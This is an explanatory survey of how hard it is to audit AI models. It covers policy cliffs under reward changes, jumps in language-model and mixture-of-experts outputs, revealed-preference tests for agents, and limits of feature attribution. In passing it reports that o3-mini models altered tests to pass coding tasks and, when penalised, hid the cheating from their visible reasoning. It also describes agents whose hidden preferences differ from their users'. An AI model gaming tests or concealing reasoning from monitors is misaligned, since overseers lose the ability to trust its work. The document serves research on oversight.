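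Low numerical precision is another obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the query attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and cannot handle the larger 16-bit image networks it studies. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, compared with 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit. Rounding can therefore hide the small output changes that reveal a slope.

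A language model also has billions of parameters. Its users can normally change its input only by whole tokens, so they could not approach a kink in ever smaller steps even if the model had one.

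## Language-model choices that jump

A choice can jump even when the scores behind it change gradually. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, illustrate this with an agent that moves around a grid and earns a reward of c·x at horizontal position x, where c is a fixed number. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Suppose that x runs from −1 to 1 and the agent has to pick one end:

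| c | −0.1 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the left end | 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.1 |
| Reward at the right end | −0.1 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Best choice | left | left | right | right |

Raising c from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the reward by at most 0.002 at any position, but it sends the agent to the opposite end. The best available reward is |c|, which has a kink at c = 0 but no jump.

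Near the jump, going to the wrong end reduces the agent's own reward only slightly, by 0.002 at c = 0.001. People may lose far more, because the proxy reward can leave out something that matters to them at one of the ends.

Away from c = 0, a small change in c does not change the choice. Ingebrand and colleagues describe the relationship as "piece-wise continuous with sparse discontinuities". Tests at c = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would all miss the jump at c = 0.

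A change in the environment can have the same effect as a change in the reward. In a second example, an agent has to move against a treadmill to reach a room worth 10, while another room is worth 1. If the agent is only just faster than the treadmill, a slight increase in the treadmill's speed makes the room worth 1 the best choice.

### The policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this result for agents that act repeatedly. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the best total reward available afterwards, where a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ and γ is less than 1. If no reward changes by more than δ, no value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, changing each reward by at most 0.01 changes each value by at most 0.1.

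The best action is less stable than the values. Xu shows that the best policy varies continuously with the reward if every state has a single best action under the current reward function and all nearby ones. The policy jumps if two or more actions, but finitely many, tie for best in some state.

The proof takes a tied action that the policy does not use, raises its value by a small amount ε, and then constructs a reward function that produces the new values. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but the raised action is now the only best one. A policy that chooses evenly among the tied actions also jumps. With four tied actions, breaking the tie raises the probability of one of them from one quarter to one.

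These results require a continuous reward function and some technical conditions on the environment. Language models meet the conditions automatically because they choose from a finite vocabulary and write texts of limited length. Every function on a finite set counts as continuous, so Xu locates the instability in the step that picks the best action.

The bound on values also gives a size below which reward changes cannot make a choice jump. If the best of finitely many actions in a state leads the next by g in value, a reward change of at most δ can shrink that lead by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), so a change smaller than g(1 − γ)/2 cannot alter the choice there. This limit is 0.005 for a lead of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and zero when two actions tie for best.

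### Pass-or-fail rewards

Exact ties are rare when a reward model gives scores with many decimal places, but common when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Every line of reasoning that reaches the right answer then gets the same reward, even if the language model guessed the answer and invented the reasoning afterwards.

A tiny extra reward can decide between such replies. If two correct solutions are 500 and 800 tokens long, a penalty of 0.000001 per token gives them scores of 0.9995 and 0.9992, which makes the shorter one the only best reply. A bonus of the same size per token would make the longer one best.

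Developers can use this sensitivity deliberately. Xu cites an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, who rewarded correct answers but subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which a reply missed a requested length. Their model learned to follow the requested length and answered more accurately than a baseline with a hard limit on tokens.

### Evidence for the cliff

Xu reviews several experiments in which training produced unwanted behaviour. When OpenAI trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether tests passed, the rate of attempts to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80%. A follow-up experiment also penalized signs of cheating in the written reasoning. The agent then cheated less often, but when it did cheat, its reasoning almost never showed it.

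In another study, training Qwen2.5-7B to reason raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%.

Both cases show that training can favour behaviour that the reward fails to discourage, but neither requires a jump, because a policy that changed smoothly could also come to neglect instructions that earned no reward. Xu acknowledges that the size of the reward change in the follow-up experiment is unknown, so the experiment does not show that a small change was enough.

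In a more direct test, Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which handles text and images, with three reward models, one each for safety, human values and general tasks. Slightly modifying the safety reward model greatly changed the results on several safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also had a large effect.

The experiment compares single trained models, and Xu notes elsewhere that random sampling makes training runs differ even when the reward models are the same. Repeated runs with the same reward models would show how much of the difference came from the modification. The theorem also measures a reward change by its largest size over all inputs, so a slight modification to a reward model can be large by that measure.

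### Spreading the probability

A policy that spreads its probability over several actions can avoid the jump. One way to train such a policy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Xu proves that if the bonus has weight α and no reward changes by more than δ, the share of probability that moves between actions is at most

δ / (2α(1 − γ)).

For a single choice (γ = 0) with α = 0.05, a reward change of 0.01 moves at most 10% of the probability. In the c·x example, raising c from −0.001 to 0.001 raises the agent's chance of going right only from 49% to 51%. The guarantee weakens when the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.9, the bound for the same reward change is 100%, so it no longer limits how much probability can move.

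In exchange for this stability, the policy sometimes chooses worse actions. The jump returns if the system always takes the most probable action, because moving from 49% to 51% changes which action is most probable.

### Values with no slope

A value function can be very irregular even when the reward is a linear function of the state. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, describe a system whose state x lies between 0 and 1 and changes to 4x(1 − x) at each step. The agent follows a fixed policy and receives a reward of x. The value of a starting state is the sum of all later rewards, with the reward after n steps multiplied by γⁿ. If γ is at least 1/2, this value function is continuous but has no slope at any point.

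Writing x as sin²θ helps explain why. Each step doubles the angle, so the reward after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). Each new term in the sum oscillates twice as fast as the last but is only γ times as high. When γ is at least 1/2, each term is therefore at least as steep as the one before, and zooming in on the graph keeps revealing new zigzags.

Harder and Peitz also bound how much the values of nearby states can differ. For this system with γ = 0.8, the bound grows roughly as the distance between the states raised to the power 0.16. To halve the bound, an auditor would have to test a point about 74 times closer.

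Adding a little random noise at every step makes such value functions differentiable. The paper's example uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without noise, an audit based on slopes has nothing to measure. A neural network fitted to the values would have slopes, but they need not reflect any slope in the true function. Some reinforcement-learning methods use the slopes of such a fitted network to improve an agent's actions.

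### Three sources of jumps in language models

Text itself is discrete, so no series of ever smaller edits leads from the answer 17 to the answer 18.

Greedy decoding, in which the system always picks the most probable token, also causes jumps. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If "yes" has a probability of 50.1% and "no" has 49.9%, moving 0.2 percentage points from "yes" to "no" reverses the answer. The model then generates the rest of the reply based on the new token.

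When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can decide which one wins. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) constructs near-ties and makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. On a two-dimensional map of these changes, the winning token flips in a salt-and-pepper pattern with no smooth regions. The experiment does not measure how often ordinary prompts produce near-ties.

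The third source is the mixture-of-experts design, which many developers use to reduce the compute needed to run large models. Some layers in these models contain many small sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each input, and only the k highest-scoring ones run. The layer's output is a weighted average of their outputs.

When the score of the lowest-scoring selected expert falls below that of the highest-scoring unselected expert, the second replaces the first. At the tie, both would have the same weight w, so the layer's output jumps by w times the difference between their outputs. The jump is small if the two outputs are nearly equal or w is small.

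*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies where these jumps occur. The inputs that produce an exact tie between experts have zero volume, so a random test will almost never hit one, but many inputs can still lie close to a tie. Most of the volume near ties is around ties between two experts, and much less is around ties among three or more.

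They also model an input that drifts at random and prove that it eventually reaches a boundary where the selected experts change. When the standard deviation of the drift in the direction of the nearest boundary equals the distance to that boundary, the chance that the input has already left its region is at least 32%.

An auditor with white-box access can measure how close an input is to a switch. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the routing margin, which is the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest score left out. If every score changes by less than half this margin, the same experts run. Because the margin varies by token, the same error in the scores can switch experts for one token but not for another.

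Small changes to the router's own parameters can have the same effect. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives an example with two experts, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs −1. The router's weights change gradually with a parameter θ, but the output is 1 when sin(x/θ) is positive and −1 when it is negative. At x = 1, the output switches 28 times as θ rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

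Tran Huu and colleagues propose gradually blending in extra experts near a boundary, which removes the jumps. Few inputs lie near a tie among many experts, so the extra computation is small. In their experiments, the change also improved performance on language and vision tasks.

### Fragmented decision boundaries

*Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024) mapped the choices of six language models on a simple classification task. The open models among them had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 128 labelled pairs of numbers, followed by a new pair for the model to label. In the simplest version of the task, a straight line separated the two classes.

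The researchers repeated the question for every point on a 50-by-50 grid, changing only the new pair of numbers. For all six models, the resulting maps had patches of one label inside areas of the other. Standard classifiers trained on the same kind of data produced smooth boundaries.

Accuracy tests gave little sign of this. On Zhao and colleagues' 100 held-out points, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B improved with more examples about as fast as that of the standard classifiers. An accuracy of 97% could mean that a straight boundary is slightly out of place, or that small patches of wrong answers are scattered across the grid. Held-out points also come from the same distribution as the examples, so they may rarely fall in parts of the grid where examples are scarce.

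Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 256 did not produce smooth boundaries, and larger models did not have clearly smoother ones. Even GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, had fragmented regions. Changing the order of the examples or the names of the labels also changed the maps. When the researchers stored Llama 2 7B's weights with 4 bits instead of 8, answers flipped mainly where the model had assigned both labels a probability near 50%, as one would expect if many of the patches were near-ties.

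Further training on the 128 examples did not make Llama 3 8B's boundaries smoother, but training a Llama model on 1,000 other classification tasks did, as long as the training changed its earlier or middle layers. Writing numbers as text therefore does not make fragmentation unavoidable.

These results date from 2024, and the models are far weaker than those of late 2026. No one appears to have published the same maps for current models. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, including Qwen-3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, on smooth and rough functions. It measures prediction error as the number of examples grows, which would not reveal isolated patches. One test in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) checks whether Llama 3.3 70B keeps a consistent boundary across 50 rewordings of an income-prediction task.

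### How smoothly the probabilities change

Away from ties, a language model's probabilities may vary gradually. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, measured this with 100 prompts about mathematics, programming and science. They made small random changes to the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model, then recorded how much probability moved between possible next tokens and how much the continuation value (here, the log-probability of the text that follows) changed.

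A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of about 0.04, so moving a tenth of the next-token probability typically changes the continuation value by about 0.004. For 95% of the perturbations, the ratio between the two effects was at most about 1.5.

That second figure is more than 35 times the fitted slope, so sensitivity varied widely. One perturbation in twenty exceeded that figure, so it is not a Lipschitz constant. The measurements describe typical behaviour on these prompts and do not bound the worst case.

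They are also compatible with jumps in what the model writes. In the yes-or-no example, moving only 0.2% of the probability reverses the answer, and at the fitted slope this would change the continuation value by 0.00008. From their description, Evans and colleagues seem to generate each continuation once and score the same text again after the perturbation, so a change in the top token would not show up as a different reply.

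Evans and colleagues suggest that paraphrases, like their perturbations, change the probabilities only slightly. But their perturbations were small random changes to the internal numbers, whereas a new word can move those numbers much further and in a particular direction. Evans and colleagues also warn that their smoothness assumption may fail for discontinuous rewards, such as a reward for the exact answer to a sum.

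Actual rewording can have larger effects, as it did on the judge's rankings in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. But Evans and colleagues measured changes in log-probability, not rankings, and a ranking can reverse after a tiny change if the competing models have similar scores.

### Agents that choose for people

Sensitivity to wording matters when an agent books flights or buys goods for someone, because the person may never see the scores behind the choice. Economists infer preferences from choices alone, an approach called revealed preference. If an agent chooses flight A when flight B is also available, they infer that it prefers A to B.

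An acyclicity test looks for loops in these comparisons, such as an agent choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. No fixed ranking without ties could produce all three choices. Under a related condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), an agent that chooses A from a set that includes B must never choose B from another set that includes A.

A loop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent chooses badly. If three flights have almost equal scores, slight differences in how the agent reads each prompt could produce a loop. The loss from picking any of the three would then be tiny by the agent's own scores.

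In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) consider an agent that may misread the menu of available options. It might overlook an option or recommend one that is not on the menu. The theory requires only that any option in the agent's reading of a menu also appears in its reading of every larger menu containing that menu. The agent then picks the option it ranks highest in its reading.

If such an agent picks B from a small menu and A from a larger menu that includes the small one, it must rank A above B, because its reading of the larger menu also includes B. Kops and Tsakas prove that a complete record of choices fits their model exactly when these comparisons contain no loop, a condition they call No Shifted Cycles.

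An agent can pass the test without revealing its full ranking. The table shows two agents that pass it. Suppose the person they work for ranks A first, B second and C third.

| Menu | First agent picks | Second agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | B | C |
| C | B | A |
| A, B | A | B |
| A, C | A | A |
| B, C | B | A |
| A, B, C | A | A |

The first agent makes the person's preferred choice from every menu except the one with only C. But its choices show only that it ranks A above B. It might rank C last, or it might rank C first and never notice it on a menu. If it ranks C first, an update that taught it to read menus correctly would make it choose C whenever C was available. Kops and Tsakas warn that an agent's recommendations can match a person's preferences even when its own preferences differ from that person's.

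A stronger assumption makes the ranking identifiable. Kops and Tsakas call it double monotonicity: the agent's reading of one menu lies within its reading of another exactly when the first menu lies within the second. They prove that an agent's choices fit this version of the model if and only if they meet three conditions:

- Its choices from pairs contain no loops.
- If it makes the same choice from a menu and from a larger menu containing it, it makes that choice from every menu in between.
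- It gives different answers to different one-item menus.

The first agent fails the third condition because it picks B both when offered only B and when offered only C. The second agent meets all three. Its answers to one-item menus show that it treats A as B, B as C, and C as A. When offered A and B, it therefore chooses between B and C and picks B. When offered A and C, it chooses between B and A and picks A. It ranks the options as the person does, but it recommends something off the menu on four of the seven menus.

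An agent that satisfies WARP and always picks something on the menu avoids this problem. Kops and Tsakas show that its choices match those of an agent that reads every menu correctly and has a fixed ranking.

Twenty options form 1,048,575 possible menus, but under double monotonicity an auditor needs to test only the 20 one-item menus and the 190 pairs to determine the choices from all of them. The assumption is hard to justify, however, because an exception could occur on any larger menu. The theory also treats a menu as a set with one fixed answer, whereas a language model receives it as text and may choose differently if the options are reordered.

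Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an agent whose choices can vary. The agent follows the person's preferences with probability α and its own otherwise. Each set of preferences gives every option a positive weight, and the chance of choosing an option under those preferences is its share of the total weight on the menu.

Suppose α is 0.5, the person's weights for A, B and C are 8, 1 and 1, and the agent's are 1, 1 and 8. Offered A and B, the agent picks A about 69% of the time, or 2.3 times as often as B. When C is also available, it picks A 45% of the time and B 10%, so the ratio rises to 4.5. A single set of weights would give the same ratio on both menus, so the change shows a mixture of two different preferences.

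A constant ratio is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agent shares the person's preferences, that it always follows them despite having different preferences of its own, or that it ignores the person entirely. Suleymanov shows how to recover α and both sets of weights when the ratio varies and the auditor can also observe the person's choices.

An auditor who sees only the agent's choices can usually recover the two sets of weights if there are at least four options, but cannot tell which set belongs to the person. An agent that follows the person 70% of the time produces the same data as one that follows its own preferences 70% of the time, if the two sets are swapped. The method also depends on the formula for choice probabilities, so an agent that favours whichever option is listed first could show changing ratios without any hidden preference among the options.

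## Explaining one decision at a time

Kops and Tsakas's tests compare an agent's choices from many menus. Someone who is refused a loan usually wants to know what led to that one decision and what would change it. Feature attribution methods give each input feature, such as income or age, a share of the model's output. Auditors often use these shares to judge how the model behaves near the input, for example whether a higher income would have helped. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that two of the most popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than guessing at such questions.

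### Dividing an output among features

Both methods compare the actual input with a baseline. The baseline can be a single input, such as an all-black image, or a distribution of inputs, such as the training data. Both methods also have two properties:

- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the output at the actual input minus the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity concerns models that are sums of separate functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … . Each feature must get the attribution that its own function would get alone.

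Integrated gradients, described in the first section, follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. Feature j gets

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + a(x − x′)) da.

Adding these terms over all features gives f(x) − f(x′), the total change in f along the line, so the method is complete except for some badly behaved functions. It is linear because, in a sum of single-feature functions, the slope in one feature depends only on that feature's function.

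SHAP switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and credits each feature with the change in output that its switch causes. It then averages each feature's credits over all possible orders. In each order the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the averages do too. If the features don't interact, a switch has the same effect in every order, which makes the method linear.

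SHAP and integrated gradients can still disagree. The function x₁²·x₂ rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). SHAP gives all the credit to whichever feature switches last and averages over both orders, so each feature gets 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. With only one feature, the two methods must agree, because completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

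### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Suppose that the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The table compares three functions of one feature:

- f(x) = x/2
- g(x) = x up to 1.5, and 3 − x after that
- h(x) = 1 − x/2 up to 1, and x/2 after that

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

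The functions f and g get the same attribution, although f is rising at 2 and g is falling. f and h are identical from 1 onwards but get different attributions. An attribution of 0 therefore doesn't mean a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded from values near zero that some eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

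Bilodeau and colleagues turn the audit question into a hypothesis test. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output is rising or falling at 2. The auditor sees only the attribution and answers by some rule, which may involve chance. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rising" across all rising functions. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falling" across all falling functions. An auditor who ignores the model and answers "falling" 30% of the time has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%, which add up to 100%.

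No rule based on the attribution can have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 100%. If a rule gives the answer "falling" 30% of the time when the attribution is 1, it is correct for f 70% of the time and for g 30%. Its specificity is therefore at most 70% and its sensitivity at most 30%. The same argument works for any other percentage.

The theorem extends this to every complete and linear method, and to any two behaviours an auditor might want to tell apart near an input. Its two main conditions are that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of that input, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour with straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet the second condition.

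The proof constructs a piecewise-linear function. It keeps the desired behaviour inside the neighbourhood and attaches a straight piece outside it, with a slope β that can take any value. For g, let the neighbourhood run from 1.5 to 2.5. The attached piece has height 1.5 at x = 1.5 and height 1.5 − 1.5β at the baseline, so the attribution is

1 − (1.5 − 1.5β) = 1.5β − 0.5.

A slope of 1 gives g itself, with an attribution of 1. A slope of 3 gives an attribution of 4, and a slope of −1 gives −2, but all three functions fall in the same way at 2. Any attribution can therefore occur with any local behaviour. By linearity, the result also holds for models with many features, because the constructed function can ignore all but one of them.

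The kinks simplify the proof, but smooth curves would work too. Limiting steepness doesn't remove the problem, since neither f nor g is ever steeper than 1.

The attribution of 1 correctly measures how much higher the output is at 2 than at 0, but that is a different question. The slope at 2 does show whether each function is rising or falling there, though only for small enough changes.

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, but attributions can also have the wrong sign often, even in a very simple class of functions. One such class is ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline has mean 0 and variance between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these functions.

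### Tests on trained networks

The theorem doesn't show that training produces functions like g, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They used five tables of data, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and examined 20 inputs per network.

For one feature at a time, the researchers made 20 copies of an input, moving the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They used the outputs for these copies to determine whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then checked how well the attributions predicted both results.

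SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. On the tables, plain slopes, SmoothGrad (which averages slopes at nearby points) and LIME (which fits a linear function to nearby outputs) sometimes did much better. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tables are simpler, which makes their slopes more informative. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so the results may not carry over to explanations that highlight whole regions.

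### What an auditor has to know already

A newer result covers more kinds of explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from the set of functions the auditor considers possible. The model's prediction for one input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is informative, in their sense, if it also rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone left open.

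| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | any differentiable function, even with limited steepness | a function with limited steepness and curvature |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Some input with a different label | any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |
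| The nearest input with a different label | (not in these classes) | any continuous function or decision tree |

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, and its depth is the largest number of tests needed to reach any output. The nearest input with a different label is informative because every closer input has the original label. In practice, programs search for a nearby input with a different label, which may not be the nearest.

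Slopes are also informative if the model is piecewise linear and the auditor knows where the pieces are. If the auditor doesn't know this, the slope at an input is uninformative, because someone could change the function in a tiny region around that input to give it any slope there without changing its outputs at a finite set of other inputs. Someone could do this at many inputs at once, so Günther and colleagues find that any finite number of slopes or SHAP explanations is as uninformative as one.

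Their definition covers only what an auditor can rule out with certainty, and they leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work. The definition is also easy to meet, because an explanation can count as informative even if it constrains the model's behavior only very close to the input.

Many scientists average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can go wrong even if every value is exactly zero. A small example shows how. Suppose that two features always agree in the data, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, equally often. The model's outputs are:

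| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing x₁ alone always changes the output by 1, but its SHAP value is 0 at both points in the data. To compute these values, SHAP also uses the model's outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the effects of x₁ cancel. At those two points, the SHAP value of x₁ is 0.5.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature has no effect if its SHAP value is zero at every possible combination of the features' individual values. They recommend shuffling each column of the data independently before computing SHAP values. Values that are small on average then guarantee that the feature has little effect on average, though it could still have a large effect on rare inputs.

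Giving each feature a single score also causes difficulty when features work together. The product x₁·x₂ is 1 at (1, 1), but starting from (0, 0), raising either feature alone changes nothing, so each score would have to be 0 even though the two must add up to 1. A single score for the pair solves this. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores for suitable groups can represent any polynomial without error. With one score per feature, the smallest possible total error grew roughly exponentially with the number of features in the cases the paper computed. That total covers every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature, which may explain part of the growth.

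Correlated features can also make attributions change after retraining. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, a model that uses only x₁ can make the same predictions on that data as one that uses only x₂. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method can rank all such features, reflect each model and give the same ranking after every retraining. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging attributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties. Averaging helps with conclusions about the data, but an auditor of one deployed model needs to know which feature that model uses.

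### Saliency maps of learned rewards

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used slopes to make saliency maps of reward models. A saliency map shows how strongly a model's output depends on each pixel of an image. They trained the models to predict known rewards so they could compare what each model had learned with the true reward.

In one environment, an agent on a grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners. The reward model received one image from before each move and one from after. Computing the true reward requires the earlier image, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the saliency maps showed that the model depended mainly on the later image. The researchers suspected that the model gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible.

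They tested this with hand-made inputs. The model gave a reward close to 1 when the goal was deleted. It gave about 0 when the grid had two goals and the agent reached one of them, and a negative reward when the grid had many goals.

Despite this flaw, a policy trained on the reward model in a new environment with two goals earned almost as much true reward as a policy trained on the true reward. The model's outputs had changed, but they were still slightly higher at a goal than elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward model would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

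They found a similar gap in two Atari games. The reward model depended mostly on the ball's position in Breakout and on the score shown on the screen in Seaquest. They then removed the score display and trained new policies with the same reward models. The table shows the true reward each policy earned.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
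| Breakout | shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display barely affected the Breakout model's outputs but made the Seaquest model's much noisier, so the saliency maps had correctly identified what the outputs depended on. Yet the Seaquest policy earned 41% as much as the policy trained on the true reward when the display was present, and 58% when it was removed. The Breakout figure fell from 39% to 35%. These percentages come from one result per case, so the differences may be partly chance.

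The best policy depends on how rewards compare, not on their absolute size. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes all the slopes but leaves the best policy the same. A small change that reverses the ranking of the two best states can alter the best policy. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ also leaves the best policy unchanged, where γ is the discount factor from the previous section. This added term can make a saliency map highlight features that have no influence on the best policy.

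In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before displaying it. They report that the result is often much easier to understand.

### Evaluating the model directly

The hand-made inputs in the grid experiment follow the approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to define the question exactly and then run the model on inputs that answer it. If a loan applicant asks whether an extra £5,000 of income would reverse a refusal, one run on the altered application is enough. For the function g, raising the feature from 1.9 to 2.1 lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.9.

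Questions about a whole neighbourhood cost more. Suppose that an auditor may raise p features by up to δ each and wants to tell a model whose output never rises from one whose output rises by at least ε somewhere. The calculation for narrow spikes in the second section applies here too. If the model has Lipschitz constant L, the output rises throughout a cube with sides 2ε/L, and the chance that n random tests find the cube is

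1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)^n.

The table shows how many tests give a 90% chance when L = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Number of features | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of up to 0.05 | 5 | 14 | 224 | 22,000 | 210 million |
| Changes of up to 0.1 | 11 | 57 | 7,200 | 22 million | 220 trillion |

Doubling the size of the neighbourhood multiplies the number of tests needed by roughly 2^p. The figures assume that the whole cube fits inside the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method based on outputs and slopes can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Simpler models may need far fewer tests.

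Auditing is harder when the auditor cannot choose the inputs. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who receives a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. Each explanation is a simple rule meant to match the model in a region around its input. To check the rules, the auditor needs other inputs in the same regions, so the amount of data required is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data in the smallest region.

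These regions can be tiny. In one example, the inputs lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, which is less than a billionth in 20 dimensions.

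## Certifying a whole function from a limited number of questions

An auditor who can choose the questions, rather than relying on a random sample of inputs, and who knows what kind of function is being tested can sometimes certify behaviour on every input with very few questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot to check that it shares the person's values.

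### Ruling out half of the possible weights

Brown and colleagues assume that the robot always maximizes a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The tester knows the features but not the weights. Because the tester knows the form of the reward, each answer rules out far more than it would in a revealed-preference test, which only checks whether some ranking fits the agent's choices.

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a garden by one of three routes. Its owner assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute and 3 to each flower bed crossed.

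| Route | Minutes | Beds crossed | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| R | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot's own penalty weights are u per minute and v per bed. If it prefers Q to P, then 4u + v is less than 2u + 3v, so v is greater than u. If it prefers Q to R, then 4u + v is less than 10u, so v is less than 6u. On a graph of u against v, each answer rules out everything on one side of a straight line. The weights that remain after both answers are exactly those for which the robot takes Q, so the two answers certify the robot for this garden. With more features, each answer rules out a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

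The same answers also determine choices that the tester never asked about. The robot will not cross an extra bed to save less than one minute, but it will to save more than six. Questions closer to the owner's exchange rate of three minutes per bed give a tighter certificate. If the robot refuses to cross a bed to save 2.9 minutes but agrees to cross it to save 3.1, its exchange rate lies between those figures. Its choices can then differ from the owner's only when the minutes saved per extra bed also fall between 2.9 and 3.1.

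The robot's preferences must be strict. A robot with u = v = 0 is indifferent between all the routes, so it might take Q during the test and P the next day.

In a larger environment, the tester lists every pair of a best action a and a worse action b in the same state. The test requires

w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for each pair, where w contains the robot's weights. Φ(a) contains the total of each feature to expect if the robot takes action a and then follows the person's best policy, with later steps discounted. Brown and colleagues prove that any robot that meets all these conditions is aligned in that environment. Many of the conditions follow from others, and the tester can remove them to leave a short test. If the robot can report its reward for individual states, a reward with k features requires at most k reports.

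### One kink breaks the certificate

Now suppose the robot's cost for flower beds may have a kink. It might be 3 per bed for the first three beds and nothing after that. This robot answers every question above as its owner would, because none involves more than three beds. But given a choice between a five-minute route across three beds and a four-minute route across 20, it crosses the 20 beds. For the robot, that route costs 13 and the other costs 14, but for the owner, the route across 20 beds costs 64.

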